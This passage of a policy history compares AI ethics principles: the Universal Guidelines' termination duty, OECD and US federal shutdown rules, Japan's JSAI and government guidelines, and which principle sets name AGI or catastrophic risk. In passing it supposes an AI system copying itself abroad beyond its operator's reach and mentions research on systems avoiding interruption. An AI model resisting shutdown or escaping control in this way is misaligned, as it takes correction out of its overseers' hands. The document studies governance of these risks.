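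If the company has kept the system on its own servers, staff can disconnect them, but a sudden shutdown might black out hospitals. The guideline makes no exception for this and doesn't require the company to prepare a replacement. If the system has copied itself to computers in other countries, the company can't terminate it alone. The owners of those computers have no duty to help, because the guideline applies only to an institution that "has established" the system.

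A duty to terminate a system therefore achieves little without an earlier duty to preserve the means of shutting it down. The guideline arguably implies this earlier duty, since an institution that makes shutdown impossible has made itself unable to meet its obligation. Other principle sets addressed the earlier stage more directly. IEEE, in its chapter on AGI, had asked developers to build systems that do not resist shutdown, and the Asilomar principle on self-improving systems requires strict control measures from the start.

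### Later rules on stopping AI systems

The OECD's 2019 AI Principles did not include a rule on shutting systems down. The OECD added one on 3 May 2024 in its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. Under this rule, there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", for overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning any AI system that might cause undue harm or that shows "undesired behaviour".

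The OECD text solves some of the problems in the termination obligation. The mechanisms must be in place before anything goes wrong, and people can use them at the first sign of undesired behaviour. The electricity company would have been expected to have them in January. It could repair the system instead of abandoning it, and the word "safely" covers the risk of a blackout. But the OECD text requires only that people be able to stop a system, whereas the Universal Guidelines require the institution to stop it, without qualifications such as "as appropriate".

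The drafting record suggests that the rule came from a later debate about losing control of AI. In a report to its governing council dated 24 April 2024, the OECD (2024) proposed the new wording "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It said this was a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. The Universal Guidelines had been available for more than five years by then, and their sponsors had taken them to the OECD before it adopted the first version of its principles in 2019. If they had been the main cause of the rule, it would probably have appeared in that version. They may have made the idea more familiar, but the OECD did not cite them as a reason for the change.

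United States federal agencies have a firmer duty to stop using some AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, introduced this duty in March 2024 with *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety and required agencies to stop using systems that did not comply. The Trump administration's replacement of April 2025 kept the duty for "high-impact" AI. It requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue a system that is not performing at an appropriate level, and to stop using the system if they cannot properly reduce the risk.

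The federal trigger is a failure to manage risk, so it can apply to a system that is fully under human control. For example, a benefits program that an official could switch off at any time counts as under human control for the purposes of the Universal Guidelines. If that program wrongly rejects thousands of applications, the federal rule could still require the agency to stop using it.

The agencies' experience also suggests what happens when an institution judges its own systems. They had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or terminate the uses concerned. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reported, after contacting 28 agencies, that some had complied, including NASA and the State Department. A few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Labor told FedScoop it had no active non-compliant high-risk uses. Other agencies had reclassified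 some of their uses. Reclassification may be correct, but it also lets an agency avoid the duty without changing the system or switching it off.

A link to the Universal Guidelines is again hard to find. When a commenter questioned whether OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) cited two statutes and OMB's long-standing power over federal information technology. As for outside frameworks, it recorded that commenters had recommended the OECD's principles and the US standards agency's risk framework. EPIC had asked the National Science Foundation in 2018 to formally adopt the Universal Guidelines, but that request is evidence only of what EPIC wanted.

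### The ban on government scores

The eleventh guideline bars national governments from keeping a "general-purpose score" on their citizens or residents. The draft had barred any score, which could have included a tax office's estimate of who is likely to underpay or a pupil's result in a national exam. The final version covers only a single score used for many purposes, such as one that affects a person's taxes, travel and school places.

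The drafters based the ban on data protection law's suspicion of universal identifiers, such as one identity number for every purpose. They thought a universal score was worse because it predetermines how a person fares in many areas of life. They also saw some risk in private scores, but reasoned that competition and regulation could restrain companies, while nothing comparable would restrain a government.

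UNESCO's 2021 recommendation also opposes the use of AI for social scoring, and the European Union's AI Act has imposed a legally binding ban since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

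The two bans overlap only in part. If a landlords' association used AI to score tenants on their friendships and social media posts, and refused flats to those with low scores, it could violate the Act but not the guideline, which covers only national governments. A government that gave every resident a general-purpose score would already violate the guideline, even if it had not yet used the score against anyone. It would have a much better defence under the Act, which would not apply if officials calculated the score without AI. OMB's 2024 policy has no equivalent to either ban because the office rejected requests to prohibit particular uses of AI.

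The Act's concern with data from unrelated contexts resembles the drafters' objection to a score that follows people across different areas of life. But China had published plans for a national social credit system in 2014, and by 2018 Western newspapers and politicians often cited it as a warning, so European legislators did not need the Universal Guidelines to think of a ban. The Act also uses neither "unitary" nor "general-purpose" to describe the scores it prohibits, which counts against direct borrowing.

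### The sponsors' claims of influence

In 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) claimed that national laws and international frameworks had adopted many of the guidelines' principles over the previous five years. CAIDP is not an independent judge, since Marc Rotenberg, who was president of EPIC when it promoted the guidelines, later worked there. The claim is true if "adopted" means only that later texts contain similar principles, but it is much too broad if it means that the guidelines influenced those texts. The drafters had found elements of the transparency right in the US Privacy Act, European data protection law and a Council of Europe treaty, so its appearance in a later law is weak evidence of the guidelines' influence.

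EPIC (2018) also described the guidelines as the first human rights framework for AI, but the Toronto Declaration came earlier, and the guidelines' drafters had listed it among their references.

The OECD's original 2019 text provides the best evidence of influence. On 17 October 2018, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on digital policy, announced that it would use The Public Voice's guidelines as its main reference on AI and propose adding them to the references behind the OECD's policy. In November, Rotenberg urged senior officials of OECD member countries in Paris to endorse the guidelines.

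Both approaches came early enough to influence the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the recommendation, the OECD's expert group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and a committee approved the draft in March. The member countries did not endorse the guidelines by name. The recommendation does not cite them either, and it acknowledges work in "non-governmental fora" without identifying any of it.

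The OECD's 2019 principles do, however, share some wording with the guidelines. The principles, as quoted in the OECD's 2024 report, called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" and for information on "the factors, and the logic" behind a decision. The guidelines included a right to human determination and a right of access to "the factors, the logic, and techniques". The word "logic" could come from European data protection law, but that law uses "human intervention" rather than "human determination". Given the timing and the lobbying, the guidelines probably influenced at least the phrase "human determination", although confirming this would require a record of who proposed it. The OECD replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight" in 2024, in the same revision that added the rule on overriding and decommissioning systems.

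## Japan: from a learned society's guidelines to the government's human-centric principles

In Japan, AI researchers and government officials were writing principles at the same time, and some of the researchers sat on the officials' panels. Their texts are similar, but it is often hard to tell who borrowed from whom. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which regulates telecommunications, had already proposed a list of principles when the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) presented its first draft in June 2016.

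### How the society wrote its guidelines

JSAI, the professional association of Japan's AI researchers, set up an ethics committee in 2014. Its nine members in 2016 were six academics, a science fiction novelist, a science writer and a business consultant, according to JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* (2016), a set of slides about the committee. They had trouble agreeing even on what AI was, so they began with the conduct of researchers. They also wanted a code because AI was booming and they feared that people outside the field would soon publish something like "three laws of AI" without thinking it through. The phrase alludes to Isaac Asimov's rules for fictional robots.

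On 6 June 2016 the committee presented a draft code of ten articles, JSAI's *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* (2016), for open debate at the society's annual conference. In *「人工知能の倫理」?*, Tutiya (2016), one of the panellists, argued that AI researchers should not yet be discussing the ethics of AI because they had not settled what they owed to society. He thought a code would help with that, but advised them not to promise what they could not do.

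The committee then collected comments online, from ethicists and from the society's editors, and finished a new version in December. The society's directors approved it in early 2017. Matsuo, the University of Tokyo researcher who chaired the committee, described these steps in a statement dated 28 February (Matsuo 2017).

The revised text was more modest than the draft. Under the draft, all AI researchers were to "enlighten" the public and, when the public was mistaken, to state what they believed was right. The final guidelines apply only to the society's members, who should learn from the public as well as inform it. The draft also required researchers who discovered misuse to demand an explanation from the culprit and, if it was unsatisfactory, to stop the misuse. Members now only have to try to prevent misuse, which is much more realistic for researchers with no legal powers.

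### What members have to do

The first eight articles of JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) cover contribution to humanity, obedience to the law, privacy, fairness, security, integrity, responsibility to society, and communication with the public. The English version is stricter than the Japanese original, JSAI's *人工知能学会 倫理指針* (2017). Members "need to eliminate the threat to human safety" in the English version but strive to do so in the Japanese. Under the English version, people who report misuse are also guaranteed to suffer no loss, whereas the Japanese version only commits members to trying to prevent such losses.

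The guidelines are equally firm in both languages that members must examine the effects of the AI they have developed and warn society about potential dangers. If a member at a software company discovered that its new model gives useful advice on making poison, Article 7 would require a public warning, but Article 2 would require respect for contracts, which probably include a confidentiality agreement. The guidelines do not specify which article takes priority.

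The guidelines also carry no penalty for choosing wrongly. Matsuo wrote that the society had no immediate plan to check submitted papers or research projects against them, although it might introduce a procedure if most members and the public wanted one. He described their purpose as "expressing what is obvious", that the society does research for the public's benefit, in order to start a conversation with the public.

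### Article 9: guidelines for AI itself

The ninth and last article extends the guidelines to AI, which must follow the other eight articles as JSAI's members do "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". "Society" here means human society, not JSAI. The Japanese version requires that AI *be able* to follow the articles. Article 9 therefore sets a condition that a future AI would have to meet to join society, and a translation program that cannot follow the articles does not violate it. Meeting the condition would not give an AI system a right to membership.

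To qualify, a home-care robot would have to protect its owner's privacy, be honest about its limitations, and avoid discrimination. Other articles are harder to apply to machines than to researchers. Under Article 8, members should constantly strive to improve themselves, which for an AI system could mean rewriting its own software. Article 5 makes members responsible for keeping AI under control, so an AI member would share responsibility for controlling itself. The committee probably did not intend either result, but both follow if AI has the same duties as the researchers.

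The June 2016 draft had no such article, but its privacy clause applied to researchers "and systems containing AI", so the committee had already given machines one duty. In his slides, Tutiya also suggested reorganising the code to reflect the special character of AI, and mentioned "the machine question", philosophers' term for whether machines can have moral standing. His comments may have prompted Article 9, though Matsuo did not say so.

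Matsuo explained the article partly in cultural terms. He thought that robots in cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* made it easy for many people in Japan to imagine AI as a member of society. He also pointed to the European debate about giving robots legal personhood. The committee wanted readers to ask what it means to be a member of society and what it would mean for AI to comply with ethical guidelines. Matsuo compared the article to Asimov's laws, although the committee had worried a few months earlier that outsiders would hastily publish laws of that kind.

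The society held another open debate on 24 May 2017, and about half the audience came from the general public. Danit Gal, who chaired the outreach committee of IEEE's ethics initiative, praised the guidelines for asking researchers to learn from society but questioned Article 9. She said people were building AI in their own image and expecting it to be as accountable as a human, even though they did not yet fully understand human intelligence. She asked whether the society should also consider giving AI rights and obligations if the Japanese saw it as a future partner.

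Matsuo replied that Japanese culture tends to treat AI as a partner, mentioning the myriad gods of Japanese tradition and *Astro Boy*. He repeated that the article was meant to start discussions. According to JSAI's summary, one panellist thought the law should recognise AI as a person. When Gal asked whether an AI partner would have freedom of expression, the panellists answered that it would deserve this freedom, because a member of society must be able to communicate to fulfil its responsibilities.

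This answered Gal's question about rights, but only in the debate, since Article 9 itself gives AI duties and no rights. The cultural argument is weaker. Affection for a cartoon robot may explain why Japanese readers find the idea of an AI member natural, but it does not help decide whether a particular machine can take responsibility for harm. Article 9 did prompt discussion immediately, drawing more questions from Gal than any of the other eight articles.

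### The committee's doubts about dangerous AI

The committee was willing to imagine AI as a member of society, but most of its experts did not think AI itself was a danger. All nine members explained their views in a journal article (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*). They had read the warnings, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and described the main fear as an intelligence that improves itself and escapes human control. The experts answered that nobody had found a workable way to build such a system. They quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

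The Japanese committee also conceded that it is very hard to prove a risk does not exist, and that experts have misjudged technologies before. It considered two pieces of technical research credible. A team at Google had analysed how an AI system can cause accidents when its designers give it the wrong objective, and researchers at DeepMind had sought to stop a learning system from avoiding interruption by its operators. IEEE's committee on AGI was working on the same two problems that year, but expected them to grow more dangerous as systems became more capable. The Japanese committee accepted that the problems were real but did not draw that conclusion.

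Matsuo and colleagues thought the people who use AI were the more realistic danger. Police in Dallas had recently killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot, and a television programme had shown a man in China who had fallen in love with a chatbot. The committee feared that chatbots could eventually persuade people to buy things or commit crimes.

These opinions help explain why the guidelines mention neither AGI nor catastrophic risk. The Japanese preamble describes the goal of AI research as autonomous AI with human-like intelligence, which is close to AGI, but the English version leaves out "human-like". The duty concerning threats to the safety of humankind is broad enough to cover a catastrophe. Article 5 addresses loss of control directly by requiring members to acknowledge their responsibility for keeping AI under control, but it does not specify how.

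The journal article is also in the files of a Cabinet Office panel on AI and society, so officials had easy access to an argument by leading Japanese AI researchers that the danger from AI itself was remote.

### The communications ministry's own list

The ministry's research institute had been holding discussions about AI since 2015, according to Matsuo and colleagues. In April 2016, at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, the ministry proposed eight principles for AI research and development, including controllability. An expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, continued the work. On 28 July 2017 it published the Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions, which set out nine principles for developers and had no legal force.

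Under the draft's principle of controllability, developers should assess in advance whether people will be able to control a system, for example by testing it in a closed laboratory before release. They should also pay attention to whether supervision will work, and whether countermeasures will, such as shutting the system down, disconnecting it from networks and repairing it. A company developing warehouse robots would check, before any customer used them, that its staff could stop them. These checks make the principle more practical than Article 5 of JSAI's guidelines, which includes none.

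The principle has two weaknesses. Developers need only do what is possible given the technology's characteristics, so a company could argue that its system is too complex to supervise effectively. The draft also allows "other trustworthy AI systems" to do the supervising, which raises the question of who supervises them.

The draft mentions AGI only in a note on its definition of AI. According to the note, the ministry mainly had existing specialised systems in mind, but AGI and other future systems could be included if they change their own output or programs by learning. None of the nine principles is specifically about AGI or catastrophe.

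The order of events suggests that the ministry influenced JSAI on controllability, even though JSAI's guidelines came out five months before the ministry's draft. The ministry proposed the principle in April 2016. JSAI's June draft had no clause on control, but its final text of February 2017 used the ministry's word, *seigyo kanōsei*. The idea may also have come from a Future of Life Institute open letter, which JSAI's committee mentioned in its journal article and which listed control as one of four requirements for robust AI. Without a record of the committee's discussions, nobody can tell which source mattered more.

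The two groups certainly had contact. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会（第６回） 議事録* (2017), the minutes of its panel's 20 January meeting, show that Matsuo and his committee colleague Arisa Ema were panel members and that an official from the ministry's institute attended. The agenda included a report on each ministry's AI work. The meeting took place after the committee had revised its guidelines but before the society released them.

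At the May 2017 debate, Ema compared the texts by researchers and officials. According to JSAI's longer report, she put most of JSAI's guidelines under research ethics, meaning the responsibilities of researchers. The ministry separated rules for engineers from effects on the public, and the Cabinet Office panel focused on public anxiety. In her comparison, only the Asilomar and IEEE texts discussed AGI.

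### The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

In 2018 the Cabinet Office set up a new council to write principles for the whole government. Its chair was Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, who also chaired the ministry's Conference toward AI Network Society, and its vice-chair was Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory. Ema was also a member, which gave the society a direct connection to the drafting, but the ministry's group had a stronger one through Sudoh. The government adopted the council's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019, a few months before the G20 agreed on AI principles under Japan's presidency.

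The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the seven principles as human-centricity; education and literacy; data protection; ensuring safety; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. According to the fourth principle, whose Japanese title refers to "security", AI may not respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and society should not depend on one AI system or a very small number of them.

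| Subject | JSAI guidelines, 2017 | Ministry's draft, 2017 | Social Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | The society's members | Developers | Government and society as a whole |
| Controllability | Part of the security article | Separate principle | No separate principle |
| Protecting people who report misuse | Yes | No | No |
| AI as a possible member of society | Yes | No | No |
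| Public education about AI | Part of communication with society | No separate principle | Separate principle |
| Fair competition | No | No separate principle | Separate principle |

The council kept privacy, fairness and respect for human rights, but almost everyone who wrote AI principles in those years included these, so they may not have come from JSAI's guidelines. The omissions are easier to interpret. Article 9 described AI as a possible member of society, while the Social Principles describe it as a tool that people should use to develop their own abilities. With "human-centric" in its name, the council could hardly have kept Article 9 without a long explanation.

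The loss of controllability as a separate principle probably has more to do with the intended audience. Controllability is a requirement for developers, and the council mostly wrote about how society should change to make good use of AI, which it called becoming an "AI-Ready Society". In the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, the seven principles for society take up about four pages. The section on research, development and use takes up less than one, and in it the council left developers and businesses to set their own detailed principles.

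The Social Principles begin by referring to challenges that "endanger the survival of humankind", such as environmental problems, economic inequality and the depletion of resources. They then present AI as a key technology for solving such problems. They do not describe AI itself as a threat to human survival, and none of the seven principles mentions AGI or loss of control, or deals with a catastrophe caused by AI.

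Officials had read the non-governmental lists by the middle of 2019. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AIガイドライン比較表* compares the values in the government's texts with those in texts by JSAI, IEEE, the Future of Life Institute and others. But the table includes the OECD's principles of 22 May 2019, so the ministry compiled it too late to show what influenced the Social Principles. It could have influenced the ministry's next text, *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン*, the voluntary guidelines for AI use that the Conference toward AI Network Society published on 9 August 2019.

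### The law of 2025 and the current guidelines

In April 2024 the communications ministry and the economy ministry merged their earlier guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, which they have since updated. Nine of the ten common principles in the guidelines come from the seven Social Principles of 2019, because the ministries split the principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three. The tenth is safety. Under the guidelines, developers of the most advanced systems should also follow the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, which covers biological and nuclear risks and models that copy themselves. Those risks therefore entered Japanese guidance through an agreement between governments rather than from JSAI.

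Japan's parliament passed its first general law on AI in May 2025. It promotes research and use, and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to write a national AI plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and it can advise the companies involved. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for those that do not. The law lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the dangers of improper use, but does not mention AGI or loss of control.

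JSAI's committee has remained active and has given awards for work on the ethical, legal and social issues of AI. The society published a message about large generative models in April 2023 and recommendations for its 40th anniversary in June 2026. However, companies now have government guidance to follow. The electronics industry association JEITA used the two ministries' guidelines as its Japanese examples when it introduced its members' work on AI ethics in *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組* (2026).

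## Which principle sets named long-term or catastrophic risks

Of the principle sets described so far, only the Asilomar list names catastrophic or existential risk, though some of the others name AGI or loss of control. This matters for tracing influence because officials who relied on the Montreal Declaration, for example, would have found no warning about superintelligence in it.

The comparison also includes several smaller sets. Five technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*), and its *Tenets* contain eight commitments. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, issued a statement on algorithms in 2017 and a new code of ethics in 2018. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, published *10 Principles for Ethical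 Artificial Intelligence* in 2017. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* followed in May 2019. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a company's own text, included for contrast.

Each set gets the highest grade that any of its clauses reaches, not counting introductions. The grade for the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which runs to about 108,000 words, covers only the eight general principles.

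| Grade | Set | Clause behind the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophe or extinction | Asilomar AI Principles | Principle 21 |
| Names AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement | Ethically Aligned Design, versions 1 and 2 | Chapter on AGI and superintelligence (chapter 4 in version 1) |
| Names AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement | Beijing AI Principles | "Long-term Planning", the last of 15 unnumbered principles |
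| Names AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement | OpenAI Charter (company text) | "Long-term safety", the second of four sections |
| Names loss of control only | Universal Guidelines for AI | Guideline 12 |
| Names loss of control only | Japanese Society for AI's guidelines | Article 5 |
| Names loss of control only | UNI Global Union's principles | Principle 4 |
| Asks for general safety or caution | Montreal Declaration | Principle 8 |
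| Asks for general safety or caution | Toronto Declaration | Second step of companies' due diligence |
| Asks for general safety or caution | Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition | General principle 7 |
| Asks for general safety or caution | Partnership on AI's tenets | Tenets 6(4) and 6(5) |
| Asks for general safety or caution | ACM Code of Ethics, 2018 | Principle 2.5 |
| Says nothing relevant | ACM statement on algorithms, 2017 | None of its seven principles |

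The grades measure only how explicitly a set names a danger, so a clause with a low grade can require more than one with a high grade. For example, Guideline 12 requires an institution to switch a system off, while the Beijing clause only encourages research.

### The Partnership on AI, the ACM and UNI

Tenet 6(4) commits the Partnership's members to AI that is robust, reliable and "operates within secure constraints". Tenet 6(5) opposes uses that would violate human rights and promotes technologies that "do no harm". Neither mentions AGI or catastrophe, although people worried about both were close to the organisation. Its early website carried an endorsement from Nick Bostrom, according to Partnership on AI. One of its programmes was on safety-critical AI. The programme's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI* (2021), called safety "a pressing longer-term question", but the examples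 on the early website were healthcare and transport.

The ACM's 2018 code covers all of computing. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reported that the code calls on members to take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing them as the system changes, or not deploy it. This rule would be demanding for a very capable AI system, but the code does not single out such systems. The 2017 statement is narrower. It deals with matters such as explanation, data and audits, and its testing principle is about discrimination.

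UNI's fourth principle requires "legal persons", a category that includes companies, to keep control of machines at all times. Under its seventh, every AI system should include a check that its use respects workers' rights, and must shut down if there is a failure. For this check, UNI Global Union suggested an algorithm called "8798", evidently named after the two International Labour Organization conventions on union rights, numbers 87 and 98. A scheduling program that gave union members the worst shifts would therefore have to shut down even if managers could correct it at any time, although the Universal Guidelines would allow it to keep running.

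In its introduction, UNI called a global convention on ethical AI the most viable guarantee of human survival. None of the ten principles expands on this claim, although the tenth would ban lethal autonomous weapons.

UNI's principles list a news article about the Asilomar Principles among their sources, and they copy some of Asilomar's wording. Asilomar's Principle 12 gives people the right to "access, manage and control" the data they generate, because AI systems can analyse and use it. UNI's version uses the same three verbs and the same reason but gives the right to workers. Its sixth principle repeats Asilomar's Principles 14 and 15 almost word for word, and its tenth combines "arms race" and "lethal autonomous weapons" from Principle 18. UNI took nothing from Asilomar's five principles on longer-term issues. Whoever copied the other lines had probably seen those five as well, so catastrophic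 risk was already being left out when one non-governmental group borrowed from another.

The copied line "benefit and empower as many people as possible" is older than Asilomar. It appears in the Partnership's first tenet, from 2016, as a goal to ensure for AI technologies, and Principle 14 uses the same words. The phrase in a government text could have come from any of the three documents.

### Beijing's long-term planning clause

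The Beijing principles came out on 25 May 2019, three days after the OECD's. The clause on long-term planning encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. It also recommends considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature. Augmented intelligence is an odd term to list with the other two, since it usually refers to software that helps people think, such as a program that highlights possible tumours for a radiologist.

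Asilomar's Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to rewrite their own code and improve rapidly. Beijing's clause calls for research on such systems but places no duty on the laboratory that builds one. Another Beijing principle, "Control Risks", does call for continuous efforts to make AI more controllable, but it applies to every system in the same way, however powerful.

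The clause can be traced to the December 2018 comparison of principle sets, co-written by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was also the lead drafter of the Beijing text. The comparison recommended "long-term strategic design" for AGI and superintelligence, so that people could prepare for "potential risks". Five months later, the same three ideas appeared in the Beijing text in nearly the same words. Zeng also knew the Asilomar list well, because the comparison quotes it, so Asilomar probably had some influence on the decision to include the subject.

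The Beijing text is only partly non-governmental. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led its release jointly with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industrial league that involved Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Packt Hub reported that China's science ministry and Beijing's municipal government back the academy. A research centre of the same ministry had supported Zeng's comparison of principles.

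The text counts as a principle set because a research institute issued it rather than a ministry. But its drafters were not independent of the government in the way that Amnesty International is. If a later Chinese policy mentions AGI, the ministry behind it may have held that view from the beginning, in which case the resemblance would be poor evidence that outsiders influenced the state.

TechNode (2019) judged that the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's, partly because it acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence, but noted that it lacked concrete steps for implementation.

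### How often AI ethics documents mention these risks

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey that codes for long-term or catastrophic risks. It covers 112 English-language documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Public bodies wrote 54 of them, companies 26, and non-governmental organisations, including universities and professional associations, 32. Two people read each document and scored 25 topics as absent (0), minor (1) or substantive (2), then spent more than 40 hours resolving their disagreements.

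Of the 25 topics that Schiff and colleagues examined, "AGI and existential threats" was among the six with the least attention, while "safety and reliability" was among the top five. The documents that discussed AGI and existential threats mostly described these concerns as uncertain or unrealistic and gave them low priority, so a count of mentions overstates how many drafters were worried. Non-governmental documents covered 15.5 topics on average, compared with 16.6 for public bodies and 12 for companies, but Schiff and colleagues do not single out AGI as a difference between sectors.

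Zeng and colleagues used a cruder method. They searched their 27 sets for keywords and words of similar meaning, and counted a topic as covered if any of these appeared at least once. The original keywords for this topic were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". The search could miss a set that warned of human extinction in other words, and would include one that called superintelligence a fantasy. Although one matching word was enough, most sets did not count as covering the topic.

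*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and reported that none of them discuss AGI. An earlier preprint covering 21 of them (Hagendorff, 2019) also reported no discussion of existential threats. Both findings are wrong, because the sample includes the Asilomar Principles, the Beijing principles, the OpenAI Charter and the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which has a chapter on AGI.

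Hagendorff's coding rule does not justify the result. He ignored isolated mentions unless a guideline was so short that it consisted entirely of brief mentions, and this exception applies to the Asilomar text (646 words by his count), the Beijing text (766) and the OpenAI Charter (441). The correct figure is at least four of the 22 guidelines, or 18%. By comparison, he found safety or cybersecurity in 16 and human oversight or control in 12.

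The type of author explains little about those four. Hagendorff classed the Asilomar Principles as science, the OpenAI Charter as non-profit, IEEE's document as industry, and Beijing's as a mixture of science, government and industry, but Zeng and colleagues put IEEE with the non-profits and OpenAI with industry. With so few texts, reclassifying one can change which sector appears to care most about AGI.

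*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also reviewed AI principles and likewise found few documents that urged caution about dangerous capabilities or addressed future systems.

### Who convened each text

What the people in charge of drafting already worked on is a better guide to whether a set of principles named long-term or catastrophic risks than the type of organisation. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks, convened Asilomar, and one of its staff helped lead IEEE's committee on AGI. Beijing's lead drafter had just published a recommendation that principles cover such risks. OpenAI's stated mission was to build AGI safely, and in its charter it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

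The other conveners also wrote about their own fields. Human rights groups wrote about discrimination, privacy campaigners about decisions based on personal data, and trade unions about work. The Montreal team asked the public about everyday technology in the near future.

The Montreal and Toronto declarations both had drafters who knew the Asilomar list, but knowing about extreme risks was not enough to get them named in a declaration.

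The sets that name AGI are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Asilomar and IEEE's chapter both have ties to the Future of Life Institute and both use Bostrom's common good principle, and Beijing's drafter had studied the Asilomar text. Much of the AGI language in these three non-governmental or partly governmental sets may therefore come from one small network of researchers.

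### Why most sets are silent

Some principle sets may omit long-term or catastrophic risks because drafting by consensus removes whatever people disagree about. IEEE's reviewed First Edition omitted the AGI chapter, which fits this explanation quite well, though IEEE gave timing as the reason. Montreal's committee deliberately kept its draft principles uncontroversial. If this explanation is right, the omission is weak evidence of what individual drafters believed.

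The Asilomar principles had the strictest known consensus rule of any of these sets, yet they contained the most explicit warning. The Future of Life Institute's 90% threshold seems to have weakened the wording rather than removed the subject. A high threshold removes a subject only if enough voters object to any mention of it, and these voters had been invited to a conference on beneficial AI. Trade unionists or privacy lawyers might have voted differently, but there is no sign that anyone asked them.

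The other explanation is that drafters thought the risks were speculative and a distraction from present harms. There is direct evidence from Japan that some thought them speculative, since most of the experts on the society's ethics committee considered the danger from AI itself remote. In principles quoted by Zeng and colleagues, IBM denied that its systems would realistically attain "consciousness or independent agency".

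Hagendorff defended the omission of AGI, calling it "purely speculative", although he accepted that guidelines could discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research. He suggested that guidelines ignore AGI because most were written by computer scientists, who know the technology. The principle sets do not support this explanation. A political philosopher co-directed the Montreal process, which left AGI out, while a researcher at an institute of automation added it to the Beijing text. Many signatories of the Future of Life Institute's list were also AI researchers.

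The worry that long-term risks distract from present ones continued after 2019. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they take long-term risks seriously, but argued that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance and that accountability should come first. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to commentators who had dismissed existential risk from AI, argues for caring about both kinds of risk, since regulation has to deal with both. It accepts that resources are limited but treats this as a reason to work on the two together.

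The argument that long-term risks distract from other concerns is stronger for research budgets and parliamentary time than for a list of principles, where adding a sentence takes little away from the rest. The Asilomar AI Principles list 18 other principles before the long-term ones, including two on privacy and two on sharing the benefits of AI. If there was any distraction, it came later, when people chose which of the 23 principles to discuss.

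## Legislatures that adopted the Asilomar Principles by name

In the summer of 2018, both houses of California's Legislature endorsed all 23 Asilomar Principles, including the five on longer-term issues. No other legislature appears to have done so. An Assembly member proposed a second endorsement in 2023. The Senate never voted on it, although one database of AI policy lists it as enacted.

### How the resolution passed

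Kevin Kiley, a first-term Republican in the California Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) on 5 April 2018. A month earlier, technology experts had briefed lawmakers on AI, including bots that meddle in elections, algorithms that keep people on social media, and vehicles and drones that could displace hundreds of thousands of workers, as Ulloa (2018) reported in *Artificial intelligence can transform industries, but California lawmakers are worried about privacy*.

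Kiley thought the Legislature had considered AI only in "a fairly limited and narrow way", and he expected AI to disrupt almost every area of policy. He told Nick-Kearney, in *Kiley*, that he was using the resolution to begin the dialogue between AI researchers and policymakers that the third Asilomar principle calls for. He also stressed the principles' signatories, who included the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple.

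The dates and votes below come from Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), and the length of each discussion from CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018).

| Date in 2018 | Stage | Discussion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Assembly privacy committee | 20 minutes | 10–0 |
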